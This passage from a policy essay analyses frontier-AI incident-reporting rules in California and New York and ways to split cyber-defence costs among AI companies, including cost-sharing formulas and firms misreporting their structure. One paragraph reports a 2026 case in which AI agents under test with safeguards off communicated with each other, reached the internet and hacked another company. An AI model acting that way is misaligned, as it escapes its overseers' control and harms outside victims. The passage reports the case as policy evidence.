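A cyberattack can meet the definition of a catastrophic risk only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. Suppose criminals directed a model to break into 500 hospitals one at a time, and each hospital lost 3 million dollars. The losses would total 1.5 billion dollars, but developers would probably not have to report any of the attacks.

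An incident in July 2026 shows how narrow the definition is. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Narayan, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, 2026). The attack would meet the definition only if it injured somebody, did a billion dollars of damage, or involved the agents deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls.

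When an incident does qualify, the report must give its date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The agencies may be able to ask for more, but neither law requires developers to report:

- what victims spent on defence or repairs
- which other companies' models, computers or products played a part
- which earlier model a developer built on or learned from
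- how many people downloaded or used a model
- how well deployers' safeguards worked.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that California gives developers 15 days to file a report, while New York gives them 72 hours. Both deadlines make sense for warnings, but victims will rarely know their costs that soon. Developers may amend a report later but don't have to.

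The reporting duties apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Hosts and deployers fall outside the laws unless they also train such models. An open releaser might also fall outside them if its model learned from a stronger model's answers, because training this way can take much less computing power. Members of the public can also file reports, so a hospital could report an attack, but officials don't have to review its report.

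These gaps are understandable in laws meant to warn of catastrophes. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say that California will have to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New state recommendations would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These tests would give officials better figures for capability, but not for defence spending.

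### Trade secrets and competition law

Much of what the two states do collect will stay confidential. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual summaries will be anonymous. Developers may also remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, though they must keep the full versions for five years. Both states can pass incident reports to other government bodies, so a public agency running a levy might be able to see them, but a company contesting its bill probably couldn't.

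Even the bills can reveal secrets. In model 1, H knows that its own stand-alone cost is 20 million dollars and that it owes 5.83 million. If H also knows that there are four players and that only D ranks below it, it can work out D's stand-alone cost x from

x ÷ 4 + (20 − x) ÷ 3 = 5.83

The answer is 10 million, a figure D may have given officials in confidence. Officials could publish less about the method, but then H couldn't check its bill.

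Competition law limits what the companies can tell one another. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from properly sharing technical information about cyber threats. Figures on customers, usage, revenue and planned releases are more sensitive, because rivals could use them to coordinate prices or slow competition. Each company could instead send its figures to a public agency, which would largely avoid the antitrust problem as long as the agency didn't share them with the other companies.

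### Companies that pose as several

A company may also misreport how many companies it is. Suppose 60 million dollars of defence is necessary if a host is present together with at least one of k equivalent open models, each from a different releaser. In a random joining order, the host adds the whole cost unless it comes first, so it pays 60 × k ÷ (k + 1). If the host does come first, the next company to join adds the cost, so the releasers together pay 60 ÷ (k + 1). In million dollars:

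| Number of releasers, k | Host | All releasers together | Each releaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

This is reasonable if the releasers are independent, because each is then easy to replace and the host isn't. But a single releaser could publish its model through five companies and cut its total bill from $30 million to $10 million, leaving the host to pay the other $20 million. If officials treat companies with the same owner as one player, or use the Owen value, the releaser pays $30 million again.

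Competing releasers would have little reason to expose the trick. If O and an independent releaser each owe 10 million dollars and O poses as five companies, O's total falls to 7.1 million and its competitor's to 1.4 million. Only the host loses, so officials would probably depend on the host to complain.

Splitting can also raise a company's bill. If O posed as two companies in model 1, it would owe 75.7 million dollars instead of 65.8 million, because both companies would owe a share of every layer of defence. So the same company might want to pose as several companies for one part of a bill and as a single company for another.

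The RAISE Act has some useful tools against false splitting. It combines the revenue of companies under common control to determine which developers are large. Privately held large developers must also list anyone who owns at least 5 per cent of them or did in the past five years. But a releaser whose group earns less than 500 million dollars a year doesn't have to file this list.

Ownership records also don't help with copies that strangers upload. If four unrelated people republish O's model and officials count each of them as a releaser, O's bill falls from $30 million to $2 million even though O deceived no one. Officials would need reliable evidence of where each model came from so that they could group copies by original model as well as by owner.

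### Whether companies would tell the truth

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules that give people a reason to report honestly. Suppose two companies could share a monitoring service that costs 10 million dollars, whether one or both use it. It is worth 8 million to company A and 7 million to company B, but only each company knows its own figure. There are several ways to divide the cost:

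- Charge each company whatever the other's stated value leaves uncovered. A pays 3 million and B pays 2 million. Neither can gain by lying, and they buy the service exactly when it is worth its cost. But the payments cover only half of the bill.
- Offer the service at 5 million each, and at 10 million to one company if the other refuses. Neither can gain by lying, and the payments always cover the cost. But if the service were worth only 4 million to B, B would refuse and A wouldn't pay 10 million, so they would go without a service worth 12 million to them together.
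- Charge in proportion to stated values. If both are honest, they make the right decision and cover the cost. But A can lower its payment from 5.33 to 3.64 million by claiming a value of 4 million.

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, in general, no cost-sharing rule can always make honesty everyone's best choice, always lead the group to the efficient decision, and always collect payments that match the cost.

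In 2001, Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker studied how a group can share costs if it accepts some loss of efficiency. They considered services for which the cost a user adds never rises as more users join. One method offers each user the service at their Shapley share and recalculates the shares whenever someone refuses. Users then gain nothing by misstating how much they value the service, and their payments cover the full cost. Among a broad class of methods with both properties, this one has the smallest worst-case loss of efficiency.

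These results apply only partly to compulsory charges, because they concern people who can decline a service and who know what it is worth to them. An AI company can't decline a levy, and its private knowledge is about how much cost it causes. Officials can therefore reduce the temptation to lie by ensuring that a company's statements never affect its own bill.

De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman showed in 2008 that this is possible with four or more participants. Each participant reports only what it thinks the others' relative shares should be, and the shares still add up to the whole. But F and O could agree to shift the blame to H and D, and the method can't reveal facts that only one company knows, such as how O trained its model.

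Officials would need audits and penalties to get those facts. Suppose F licensed its model to O and could save 27.5 million dollars by hiding the licence. If an audit had a one in four chance of catching F and making it pay the missing amount plus a fine, the fine would have to exceed 82.5 million dollars to make hiding the licence more expensive, on average, than reporting it. The RAISE Act caps fines at 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, so a levy would need much larger penalties or much better audits.

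Green and Laffont's result applies more directly to the size of the bill. If AI companies pay for hospitals' defences, hospitals have a reason to exaggerate what they need. In general, officials can't simultaneously get honest answers, the right amount of defence, and payments that exactly match the cost. A government can cover a shortfall from taxes, however, so it may be willing to give up exact cost recovery.

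### Simpler methods and what they lose

Officials could avoid most of these estimates by using a simpler method. The table applies several such methods to the 60-million-dollar cost that arises from a host and either of two independent open models. The revenue formula assumes annual revenue of 5 billion dollars for the host, 4 billion for releaser 1 and 1 billion for releaser 2. The last column shows the total that companies pay beyond their Shapley shares, in millions of dollars.

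| Method | Host | Releaser 1 | Releaser 2 | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Two classes, split equally inside each | 30 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Proportional to revenue | 30 | 24 | 6 | 14 |
| Equal split among all companies tagged | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Grouping companies into a few classes saves the most work. If the only players were labs, open releasers, hosts and deployers, officials would need 15 coalition costs for 30 companies instead of over a billion. But a careful company would pay for careless ones in its class, and the method doesn't account for how easily companies in the same class can replace one another. Five independent releasers, for example, would together pay 30 million dollars instead of 10 million.

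Tagging means listing the companies involved in each cost and splitting the cost equally among them, which gave the exact Shapley value in model 2. The large error in the table arises because the host is essential and each releaser is replaceable. Officials could correct this by recording that the cost arises only with the host and at least one of the two models, then using the formula with k. That takes one more judgement for each cost, which seems worthwhile to remove a 20-million error. A more serious weakness is that tagging can't divide a cost when investigators can't identify the companies involved.

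An expert panel could simply choose percentages, as juries do. It could weigh confidential evidence and unusual facts that a formula would miss, but another panel might reach a different answer. Taking the median of the experts' figures for each company limits the influence of one biased member. The medians may not add up to the bill, though. Suppose three experts propose the following shares:

| | F | O | H | D | Total |
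|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Expert 2 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Expert 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Median | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

Scaling the medians up would make them total 100, but F would then pay 25 per cent because of a disagreement that was partly about H. A panel would probably be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether two models were close substitutes.

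A proportional formula needs the fewest figures and leaves the least to argue about. Young and colleagues preferred one to the water planners' separable-costs method, provided that the measure used to set the shares seemed fair and nobody could dispute its values. The RAISE Act already requires large frontier developers to pay pro rata shares of the state's cost of administering the law, though the provision doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to.

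Revenue is easy to audit but can be a poor guide to defence costs. If O gave its model away and earned nothing, a revenue formula would charge it nothing in model 2, where its Shapley share is 45 million dollars. Usage might be a better measure, but officials could count it only for models hosted on servers. Nobody has yet found a unit for AI models that works as well as tonnes of carbon dioxide do in the climate laws.
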